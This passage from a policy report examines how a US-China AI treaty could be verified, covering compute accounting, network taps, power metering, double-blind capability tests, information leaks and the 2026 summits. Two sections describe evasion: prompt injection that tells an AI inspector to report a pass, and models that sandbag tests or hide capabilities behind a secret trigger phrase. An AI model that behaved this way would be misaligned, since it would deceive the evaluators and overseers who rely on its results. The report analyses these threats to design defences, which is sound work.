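| Where the chips are | An identity built into the server hardware, with audits of its location |
| How the prover uses them | Declared jobs, compared with measurements of power and network traffic |
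| Which model they have loaded | Attestation by the chips |

Lucid does not see the institute's plan of attack in advance. The attackers will try to forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, send hidden network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Lucid wants the system to detect any unauthorised move of a GPU and any network traffic above an agreed limit. It also aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be accurate enough to spot large discrepancies, but not to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ operations at a large site. A forbidden run of that size, spread over ten days, would account for only about 2 per cent of the work of a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed.

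Lucid's pilot will not show whether verification can work without trusted chips, because part of its evidence comes from attestation. The pilot also records measurements of network traffic rather than the full contents, so it cannot support the kind of re-execution that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Lucid plans to develop separate prototypes for re-execution.

The pilots address a weakness in the field. Lucid reports that Amodo's own review found significant progress in re-execution algorithms, but rated the security of the checking servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests of re-execution had not begun. Lucid says its system is not ready for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

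These judgements make the more optimistic timetables hard to accept. The system overview aims for deployment within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are design targets, not estimates from a working system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trading, which gives some reason for confidence, but those taps do not have to keep out a foreign intelligence service or satisfy two rival states.

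The design is also still changing. Cankaya has since called version 0.2 of the overview outdated because he had underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs might replace the sealed facility. He also thinks methods less intrusive than network taps look promising. Either change would leave the two sides with less equipment to guard, but the verifier would still need an independent record of what the chips did.

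### Only the data centres on the list

The taps can account only for data centres that the verifier knows about and can help to guard. A secret site could break the cap without sending any data through a monitored gateway. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden sites from their design, and Lucid accepts the same limit.

A monitored data centre could help a hidden one without breaking any rule that the taps can check. Suppose an approved model writes a trillion tokens in reply to ordinary requests, and the text leaves through the gateway. Every reply would pass re-execution. A hidden site could then use the text to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which would take 1,000 H100s about 27 hours at half their peak speed. The taps would record that the text left, but not how it was used.

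Cankaya has proposed an inexpensive way to improve the supply-chain records that could help reveal hidden sites. Modern processors carry unique identification numbers, and he wants TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, to publish a commitment to its list of those numbers now. The commitment would reveal nothing about the chips today, but TSMC could not alter the list later without being found out. If a treaty came into force, inspectors could compare the list with the chips in declared data centres and see how many were missing. The list would omit chips from other manufacturers, including the Chinese factories Beijing is relying on to replace foreign supplies.

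## Can a state prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

No state can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a low score on a test can have other causes. This matters if a treaty bans a capability instead of relying on training compute as a proxy for it. But a state can come close to proving that a secret model got a certain score on a secret test. In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its models without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions.

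Complete records of a finished run would establish how much compute it used, but a capability test can only sample what the model could do for any user with any prompt. A model that completes the forbidden task in a test clearly has the capability, but if it fails, someone might still get it to complete the task with a different prompt.

### Both sides have something to hide

The prover wants to hide its model, as in other checks, but here the verifier also wants to hide its test questions. A prover that knew the questions could train its model to get them wrong while keeping the underlying ability. Petrie and colleagues consider this a particularly important reason to keep tests secret. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training data of about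 half of 31 models.

Examiners need to know a good deal about building a weapon to test whether a model could help build one, so some test questions are dangerous to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that joint work on such tests could leak national-security information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

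An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) tells US agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. China would have much stronger grounds to object if the NSA used this test to judge a Chinese model.

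A prover can't tell whether a hidden test is fair. The two states could reduce this worry by first running the test on open models whose abilities they both know. A model that can do the forbidden task should fail the test, and one that can't should pass.

### How a two-sided secret test works

Suppose the treaty bans any model that scores 60 per cent or more on an agreed type of test. The check would go like this:

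1. The prover commits to its model by handing over a hash of the weights, the code that runs them and any tools the model will use.
2. The verifier commits to the questions, the marking program and the pass mark. Neither side can now adapt its part to the other's.
3. Both sides check the software in a protected environment, then load their secrets into it.
4. The environment runs the test and releases only "pass" or "fail", together with the two hashes.
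5. Whenever the prover uses the model, it shows that the hash is still the same.

The last step prevents a state from submitting weak versions of a model until one passes and then using a stronger one. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that did the opposite on a public ranking, trying 27 private versions of its model and then publishing the best. The system in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) serves the model from a protected environment, which compares the model's hash with that of the tested model and stops if they differ.

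Each side may also want to hide some of its code, which makes the third step harder. In Trask and colleagues' system, hidden code may call only functions on an agreed list. These functions do arithmetic and can't send data out, so the model's owner can't use hidden code to steal the questions. But the owner could still use arithmetic to spoil the model's answers. The verifier therefore needs to know that the same code runs when the model is in use. Even that won't expose code that spoils answers only to questions that look like a test.

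### Three ways to run the test

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model gave each answer, and a further proof can combine the answers into a score without revealing them. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such proofs on several small models. Their largest language model had only 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file, although anyone could check the proof in under three seconds.

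Proofs have since become much faster. Anthropic's FlashProve reportedly takes 9.3 GPU-seconds per request, so a test of 500 short multiple-choice questions would take about 78 minutes on one H100. A test in which the model spends hours trying to break into a computer network would far exceed FlashProve's limit on request length.

Even a fast proof requires the prover to see the secret questions, because the prover produces the proof. If the prover has already committed to the model, it can't prepare for them, but the verifier can use each set of questions only once and can't include anything it must keep from a rival. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best for tests that are public or disposable.

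Trusted hardware, which relies on attestation by the chips, can hide both the model and the test. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried it, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the model took only 71 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

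Everything in that trial was public, so it didn't show whether two organisations would trust the system with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the 2026 pilot as the first in which organisations did. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100, using unpublished questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

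| Demonstration | Model | Test | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | A sample of programming problems | 46 minutes per token |
| Trusted hardware, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of biology data | 28 minutes in all |
| Trusted hardware, Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | Three tests of 500 prompts | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
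| Trusted hardware, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unpublished safety questions | Under 5% slower, by an earlier estimate |
| Jointly guarded cluster | None yet | None yet | Unknown |

Schnabl and colleagues paid about 48 times as much per token as on an ordinary GPU, mainly because their protected environment ran on general-purpose processors. They expect GPUs with built-in protection to cut this to about five times as much. Cost is therefore not the main obstacle to attested tests, at least for models that fit on one chip.

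Trust is a bigger obstacle. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to help Google cheat. That is reasonable between companies, but much less so between rival states. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so each party can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model and the questions.

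A jointly guarded cluster, a sealed facility like the one proposed for re-running recorded work, would rely less on the chips' own security. It could hold models too large for one chip and let evaluators do more than ask questions. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things states still need to build, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one might take one to six years. The facility would also need a way to confirm that the prover brought the model it actually used.

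### An AI system as inspector

A fixed list of questions is a poor way to explore an unfamiliar model. Skilled evaluators adapt their tests as they go, but a human who studied a rival's model would remember what they saw. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that both states would design together. Inside a guarded data centre, it could attack the secret model in many ways, train it further and examine the results, then report only a short conclusion.

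The inspector would have to be competent, honest and hard to fool. The prover could hide instructions in the inspected material that tell the inspector to report a pass. Scher and Thiergart accept that such systems need better resistance to manipulation, and that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. In discussing rules for how models behave, they also warn that a developer could train a model to ignore its rules when it receives a password. An inspector trained this way could approve anything when given the password. To rule that out, the two states would have to show that the inspector lacks a hidden behaviour, which is as hard as showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

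Joint design may not be necessary, however. The verifier could bring its own inspector, and the prover could limit what leaves the facility to a single word. The verifier would then trust the inspector, while the prover would only have to trust that nothing else could get out. The inspector could accuse the prover falsely, so the prover might bring a second inspector and insist on an investigation whenever the two disagreed. It would still be hard to settle a disagreement without showing someone the evidence.

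AI systems could also check how a model is used. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one state writes and the other must run on every request and reply. It would output only "permitted" or "not permitted", and they expect it to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because serious misuse probably takes many requests. If it missed nine out of ten forbidden requests at random, it would still have a 99.5 per cent chance of flagging at least one out of 50. Someone would then have to read the flagged request, and Scher and Thiergart suggest an isolated committee from several countries.

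### What a low score can hide

Small changes to a test can have a large effect on a model's score. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and compared their results with the developer's score.

| How the model was tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Compressed copy in protected hardware | 51.4% |
| The same copy, ignoring answers the marking program couldn't read | 57.4% |
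| Uncompressed model | 58.9% |
| Developer's score, with five worked examples in the prompt | 66.7% |

With the threshold at 60 per cent, the same model would pass the first three versions and fail the last. Compression is a particular concern because Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer test a compressed copy and then use the full model. If the copy lost any dangerous capability in compression, the test would make the full model look safer than it is.

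A test can also miss a capability if it includes too few attempts. If a model completes a forbidden task 1 per cent of the time, there is about a 37 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail. A state that made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This matters most for tasks such as hacking, where success is easy to recognise and a failed attempt may have few consequences.

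The model may also underperform on purpose. Schnabl and colleagues cite research published in 2025 as evidence that language models can do this. A state could train the model to answer dangerous questions well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The verifier's questions wouldn't contain the phrase, so the model would score badly and pass. Every step of the protocol would work correctly, and the hash of the model in use would match. If the phrase were 20 random letters, the verifier would have no realistic chance of guessing it.

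Finally, the prover could add the capability after the test. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the verifier would notice it in a monitored data centre but not at a hidden site. New tools are harder to track, because software outside the protected environment can call the model without changing anything inside it. Tests that measure only whether a model refuses harmful requests are especially weak evidence about capability, because further training can remove the refusals.

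### Stronger tests

Evaluators could train the model on correct answers to similar tasks inside the protected environment, then test it again. This could bring out an ability that the model was hiding or that ordinary prompts had missed. If the score rose, the evaluators might not know whether they had uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. For a treaty this may not matter, since the prover could do the same training.

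A rule could require a model to stay below the capability threshold even after a set amount of extra training. Scher and Thiergart note that most work on preventing harmful fine-tuning assumes an attacker with less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, while a state might spend more than the original run. The draft treaty limits further training to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its training cap. A test that used the full amount would take 1,000 H100s about 2.3 days at half speed. That is affordable for a few important models, but it requires a jointly guarded cluster, and the 2026 pilot used only a single chip.

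Repeated tests would also make it harder for the prover to hide a capability. Petrie and colleagues suggest testing a model at regular intervals during training, so that a sudden fall in one dangerous skill would look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating questions after the model is in service. If the verifier could hide these questions among ordinary requests, the prover couldn't easily switch to a weaker model for the test. But the verifier may have no way to send such requests to a model that the prover uses only internally.

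Spies and economic data might also reveal that a state is using something far more capable than the model it submitted. Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses, AI research and hacking, may be hard to observe. They concede that it may be impossible to show that evaluators have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

### Why a better proof can't fix a weak test

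Suppose one in five of the models that states submit is dangerous, and a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Of 100 models, 14 would fail and 86 would pass. Six of those 86, or 7 per cent, would be dangerous. These figures already assume that the prover ran the right model, the marking was correct and nobody tampered with the result. A perfect zero-knowledge proof would confirm those assumptions, but it would not catch the six dangerous models that passed.

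South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Baker and colleagues say that a separate analysis must establish whether a score below a given threshold addresses the danger that worries governments. Cryptographers and chip designers can't supply that analysis, because it depends on research into what models can do and how to bring out those capabilities.

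A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass, because a model that completes a forbidden task must be capable of it. States could therefore use tests to trigger restrictions on models that fail, while keeping limits on compute and use for those that pass. A state would then gain less by hiding a model's abilities, since a pass would not remove those limits.

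## What would the rival still learn?

A test that releases only "pass" or "fail" can protect both the model and the questions, but the rival may learn other things, mostly from what surrounds the proofs, such as meters, cables, visitors and arguments about failed checks. The rival should not get the weights, but even if every proof and sealed machine worked perfectly, it would probably learn roughly how much computing the other state does, when its data centres are busiest and something about how efficiently it trains models.

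The table shows what a rival would learn if each method worked as intended. It leaves out the nuclear methods, which protect different secrets.

| Method | Weights | Architecture | Compute total | Data | Scale of use | Site details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of replies | Hidden | Usually revealed | Not covered | Prompts need extra protection | Number of requests | Hidden |
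| Sampled proof of training | Hidden | Rough size | Revealed in the basic version | Hidden | Number of training steps | Some, through network taps |
| Attestation by chips | Hidden | Hidden | Can be hidden | Hidden | Hours of chip use | Chip identities, perhaps location |
| Network taps and sealed facility | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Volume of traffic | Cabling and layout |
| Capability test on trusted hardware | Hidden | Sometimes revealed | Not covered | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
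| Power meter for the whole site | Hidden | Hints | Rough estimate | Hidden | Revealed | Electricity supply |
| Visits by inspectors | Hidden | Hidden | Rough estimate | Hidden | Partly revealed | Revealed |

All the methods protect the weights, and most protect the data. The scale of use is much harder to hide, because to account for everything a site does, a verifier has to measure how much it does.

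### Leaks around the proof

The statement itself reveals some information. A proof that a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations also confirms that the run took place. If a state must report every run above 10²² operations, as in the draft treaty, its rival can count the reports and see how many sizeable projects the state has.

A proof's public parameters can reveal a model's approximate size. Suppose the public running count in the 2026 training proof rises by 6 × 10¹⁸ operations with each step. If the rival guesses from common practice that a step covers 10 million tokens, it can estimate that the model has about 100 billion parameters. A proof that hides the architecture would prevent this only if it also hid the operation count.

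Traffic can reveal information even when nobody can read it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in a chatbot's reply. The network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues removes this leak by giving the verifier only hashes, but the number of hashes still shows how much traffic there was. The example site, with 100,000 GPUs and one hash for every 150 packets, would generate about 1.3 million hashes a second at full capacity. If the rate were half that, the rival would know the site was half idle.

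A tap could avoid this by combining its hashes into a Merkle tree of fixed size and sending out one root an hour. The sealed facility would then have to choose the records to check, because if the verifier chose them, it could estimate how busy the site was from how many were empty.

Power readings also show activity. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so a site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's electricity supply. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings. The rhythm depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step, the hardware and the way the work is divided, so it gives a rival hints about all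 of these, although a single frequency is not enough to tell their effects apart.

A meter closer to the chip would reveal more. *Energon* (2025) found that the power use of data-centre GPUs differed visibly between language models with different numbers of layers and attention heads. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) summarises attacks on various kinds of chip in which researchers recovered weights and private inputs from physical measurements. The states should therefore put the meter at the edge of the site and take readings no more often than necessary. Two readings a second are enough for the method Kimpson and colleagues tested.

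Such a meter is much better at showing when a site is busy than at measuring what the treaty limits. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculate how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they estimate 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running declared work, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent. If that figure also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden computation could still reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

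A rival that received a log of hardware failures could work out roughly how many GPUs were running. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day, so 24 a day would suggest about 50,000 GPUs.

Inspectors see the building, its cooling and power equipment, the makes of chip and the guards' routines. These details have become more sensitive since March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres, and reports that Iran then published a list of further targets. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could use declared locations to choose targets, but think deterrence and physical protection would reduce the risk. Knowing a data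 centre's location is also much less useful to an attacker than knowing which transformer supplies which hall.

Inspections can be narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and examining randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles were even narrower. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the vehicles or the site.

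### What a compute total reveals about skill

A compute total reveals more when the verifier also knows how well the model performs. Suppose the verifier's own developers need 10²⁶ operations to reach a certain score on a public test. The prover's model gets the same score, and the inspection shows that it took 2 × 10²⁵. The verifier now knows that the prover trains five times as efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, as in the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the prover is about a year and a half ahead.

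A yes-or-no answer can reveal this too. If the model passes a check against a cap of 10²⁴ operations, but the verifier would need 10²⁵ to match it, the prover must be at least ten times as efficient, which is a lead of about two years. The verifier would then know that the prover had something worth stealing, though not what it was, and could direct its spies to look for it.

The inference is uncertain, because better data, text from a larger model or more computation when answering can also raise a model's score. Outsiders already make such comparisons for published models. Scher and colleagues chart the training compute of notable models and give each model's score on a public index beside its name, but they had confident compute estimates for only some of them. The rival would usually lack the score of a secret military model, so it could infer little about efficiency from the total alone.

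### Why use may matter more than weights

Stolen weights would be a serious loss, but their value to a rival depends on how capable its own models already are. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the frontier. American weights could save China those months. Chinese weights would give the United States little new capability, although it could search them for weaknesses.

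Either side could learn something useful from how much inference the other runs. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that running models and continuing research together seem to account for a growing share of computing spending. Suppose a military site can produce 200 million tokens a second, and an AI agent searching for flaws in foreign software uses 100. The site could run two million such agents at once. If its activity rose overnight from 10 to 60 per cent of capacity, the rival might conclude that a large operation had begun, whichever model was running.

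This argument is still speculative, and a surge might equally come from accountants at the end of a financial year. But a rival that watched the site for months would learn its usual pattern, and could compare any change with troop movements or diplomatic events. Information about use is valuable mainly while it is fresh, so it is easier to protect by delay than model weights, which lose their value as better models appear.

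### Five questions

Coarse answers add up if the verifier may choose the questions. Suppose it knows only that a model took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations to train, and may ask whether the total is below any number it likes. Its best strategy is to split the remaining range in half each time, measured in powers of ten. If the true total is 3.8 × 10²⁵, this is what happens:

| Is the total below... | Answer | Remaining range |
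|---|---|---|
| 3.16 × 10²⁵? | No | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| 1.78 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 1.78 × 10²⁶ |
| 7.50 × 10²⁵? | Yes | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 7.50 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.87 × 10²⁵? | Yes | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 4.87 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.92 × 10²⁵? | Yes | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 3.92 × 10²⁵ |

The original range covered a factor of 1,000. Five answers narrow it to one of 2⁵ = 32 equal parts on a logarithmic scale, so the upper end of the remaining range is 1,000^(1/32), or about 1.24, times the lower end. Ten answers would narrow the total to within 1 per cent, even if every proof were perfectly zero-knowledge.

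The remedy is to fix the threshold in the treaty and allow one comparison per run. An expected answer then reveals little. If the verifier was already 95 per cent sure that a run complied, a pass gives it about 0.07 of a bit of information, whereas each question in the table could give it a full bit. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A lower threshold should apply only to later runs, because otherwise each amendment would let the verifier ask a new question about earlier ones.

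The two states could also set a budget for answers. It would have to count error messages, requests for clarification and aborted checks as well as formal verdicts, because a verifier could learn from any of them. The Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, is a precedent for settling in advance how much an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft first to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors with the agreed resolution.

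Batching hides where the activity took place. The verifier could receive one verdict on 20 data centres instead of one for each. If the batch failed, the verifier would need about five more yes-or-no answers to find a single offending site. Batching totals requires more care, because if one report covers 20 sites and the next covers 19 of them for the same period, subtraction gives the missing site's figure.

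Delaying reports would keep the rival from seeing current activity. A quarterly report published three months late would describe events that were three to six months old. But a thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in 23 days, so the verifier can't wait that long for everything. It could receive commitments and alarms immediately and routine statistics later. The commitments would prevent the prover from altering its records in the meantime, and an honest prover would rarely set off an alarm.

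### When a check fails

If the power meter gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of its five-minute readings, every site would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent a day by combining each day's readings, but a state with 100 monitored sites would still face a false accusation about every ten days. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector.

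A failed check may therefore mean a fault or a violation, and the quickest way to find out is often to look at the evidence that the system was built to hide. Baker and colleagues propose responses of increasing severity:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or records more closely, for example by checking a larger sample.
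3. The tests release more detail, and more people may see the evidence, beginning with the prover's own staff and possibly ending with the verifier reading the prover's code.
4. In an emergency, the prover switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove.

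The third step could do the most damage. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or some of the data, although stealing a large model's weights would take terabytes. They acknowledge that letting the verifier read code would break confidentiality. A verifier that wanted secrets could exploit this access by tampering with its own equipment so that honest checks failed, or by rejecting reasonable explanations. If it provoked one dispute a month and obtained 10 kilobytes each time, it would have 120 kilobytes after a year, about as much text as a short book.

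Several rules could make such provocation less rewarding. Other computers inside the sealed facility could first repeat the check, still releasing only a verdict. If that did not settle the matter, the prover could open only the disputed record, and only to experts from a third country. The treaty could also limit how many disputes the verifier may escalate in a year, but a prover could then create enough confusion to exhaust the limit before cheating.

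The prover could also be allowed to switch off its chips instead of revealing more. A pause reveals almost nothing and guarantees that no violation is continuing on those machines. At $2 an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, a pause would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $4.8 million a day. But it cannot show whether a forbidden run has already finished. It would also be dangerous at a military site, because a rival could provoke a dispute just before a crisis and force the other side to either shut down its computers or reveal secrets.

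Agreeing in advance on steps for handling glitches is still better than improvising. Otherwise, every glitch would start a negotiation about access, with each side suspecting the other's motives. But the steps probably have to stop short of full disclosure, and if they do, some disputes will remain unsettled. The verifier would then have to judge from the pattern of failures over time.

### Could military data centres be exempt?

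The simplest way to protect military secrets would be to leave military data centres out of any agreement, and there are precedents. The EU's AI Act does not cover military or national-security uses, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). In the talks before the nuclear test ban of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. Both countries then tested underground for nearly three decades.

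A general exemption would have the same effect on a compute cap. A state could relabel a data centre as military, or move a forbidden run to an existing military one. Limiting the size of exempt sites would not help much, because a limit low enough to protect the cap would leave armed forces with too little computing power. Even 100 H100s at half speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about eight months, and an armed force that relies on AI would want thousands of chips.

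In their draft, Scher and colleagues instead suggest letting sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They accept that other countries might see this as unfair. The verifier would also depend most on instruments at the sites where it has the fewest chances to check them for tampering.

A better compromise would exempt a military site's use of models, but not its training of them. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule about training does not require the verifier to check the details of other work, as long as it can confirm how much of the computing was training. One way to do this is to connect the chips in small fixed groups that are impractical for large-scale training. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. The verifier could inspect the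 connections without reading the prompts and replies. New training methods could weaken this check, and the exempt site could still generate text to train a model elsewhere.

Armed forces also want to train models on secret data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to do this in accredited data centres, starting from copies of existing models. Such training can stay within a cap. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The verifier would need to know that the number of operations was small, but not what the intelligence reports contained.

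In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues design their proposals for a treaty that may have to cover even very sensitive military uses. They expect that rules for computing in data centres could become verifiable with about five years of serious effort, but see only limited prospects for verifying AI inside weapons. That suggests a workable boundary, where a treaty covers the data centre that trained a drone's software but exempts the chips in the drone. They also advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors visiting a data centre don't also see a missile base.

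### How much do rivals already know?

Some of these leaks may do little harm because rivals already have the information. Harack and colleagues think states can discover the broad shape of one another's investments in computing and electricity without any cooperation, but they say a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another's computers are doing. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to prioritize learning both kinds of information, using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records, which suggests the agencies don't yet have a clear picture.

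The argument is therefore strong for the location, approximate size and power supply of large sites, but weaker for the daily pattern of use and the compute behind unpublished models. Even where a rival has an estimate, it could use an exact figure from an inspection to test its other sources. An agency that had assessed a site from its heat and power lines could compare its estimate with the verified number and correct its estimates for every other site in the country. This would help it find hidden data centres, which is necessary for the treaty to work, but also to choose targets.

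## Would the United States and China accept such checks?

The United States and China have not agreed to any checks on each other's AI. In 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of the announced terms includes verification. President Trump opposes regulation that would hold AI back. Some Chinese scholars want technical proof of safety but object to standards written in America. The two countries could still study verification together before they agree on any limit.

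### What the leaders have agreed

In November 2024 the two countries reached a narrow agreement about AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military uses of AI. Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 produced plans for a new dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks this dialogue among the summit's most important results. Beijing had announced it as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement.

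When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Diplomats can hold a dialogue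 despite such differences, but a verifier can't check a rule until both sides use its terms in the same way.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two ways, as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the broader version but not the narrower one. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the promise will work.

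| Summit in 2026 | Agreement on AI | What checking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Hold talks | No limit to check |
| Washington, September | Hold a regular dialogue and report incidents | A definition of an incident, and a way to discover unreported ones |
| Shenzhen, November | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Records from inside military command systems |

The Shenzhen promise would be extremely hard to verify. If the two states turned it into a precise rule that every missile launch order must carry a named officer's digital signature, the verifier would need records from the other side's command network, which is among the last things a state would open to inspection. Even a genuine signature would show only that somebody had approved the order, not that the officer had time to question the machine's advice. Data-centre computing is much easier to check, but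 the two governments have not promised to limit it.

### The American position

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. He also promised to resist anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had welcomed the September dialogue, but Stan quotes him as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

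Bessent has described the dialogue in more practical terms, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Shenzhen, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If officials regard that lead as a source of safety, they would see a compute cap as a loss of safety, even if verification worked perfectly.

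American officials also accuse Chinese organisations of already taking secrets, with no treaty in place. Fudan University researchers quote a White House memorandum that alleges "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. Someone who believes this charge could conclude that Chinese developers can't be trusted, so a treaty needs strong verification. But they could also be wary of verification because it might give those developers a new way to take secrets.

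Export controls also make such checks harder in practice. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they could still get, because China was trying to develop its own chips. If that continues, checks that rely on security features in American chips will be able to cover a shrinking share of China's computing.

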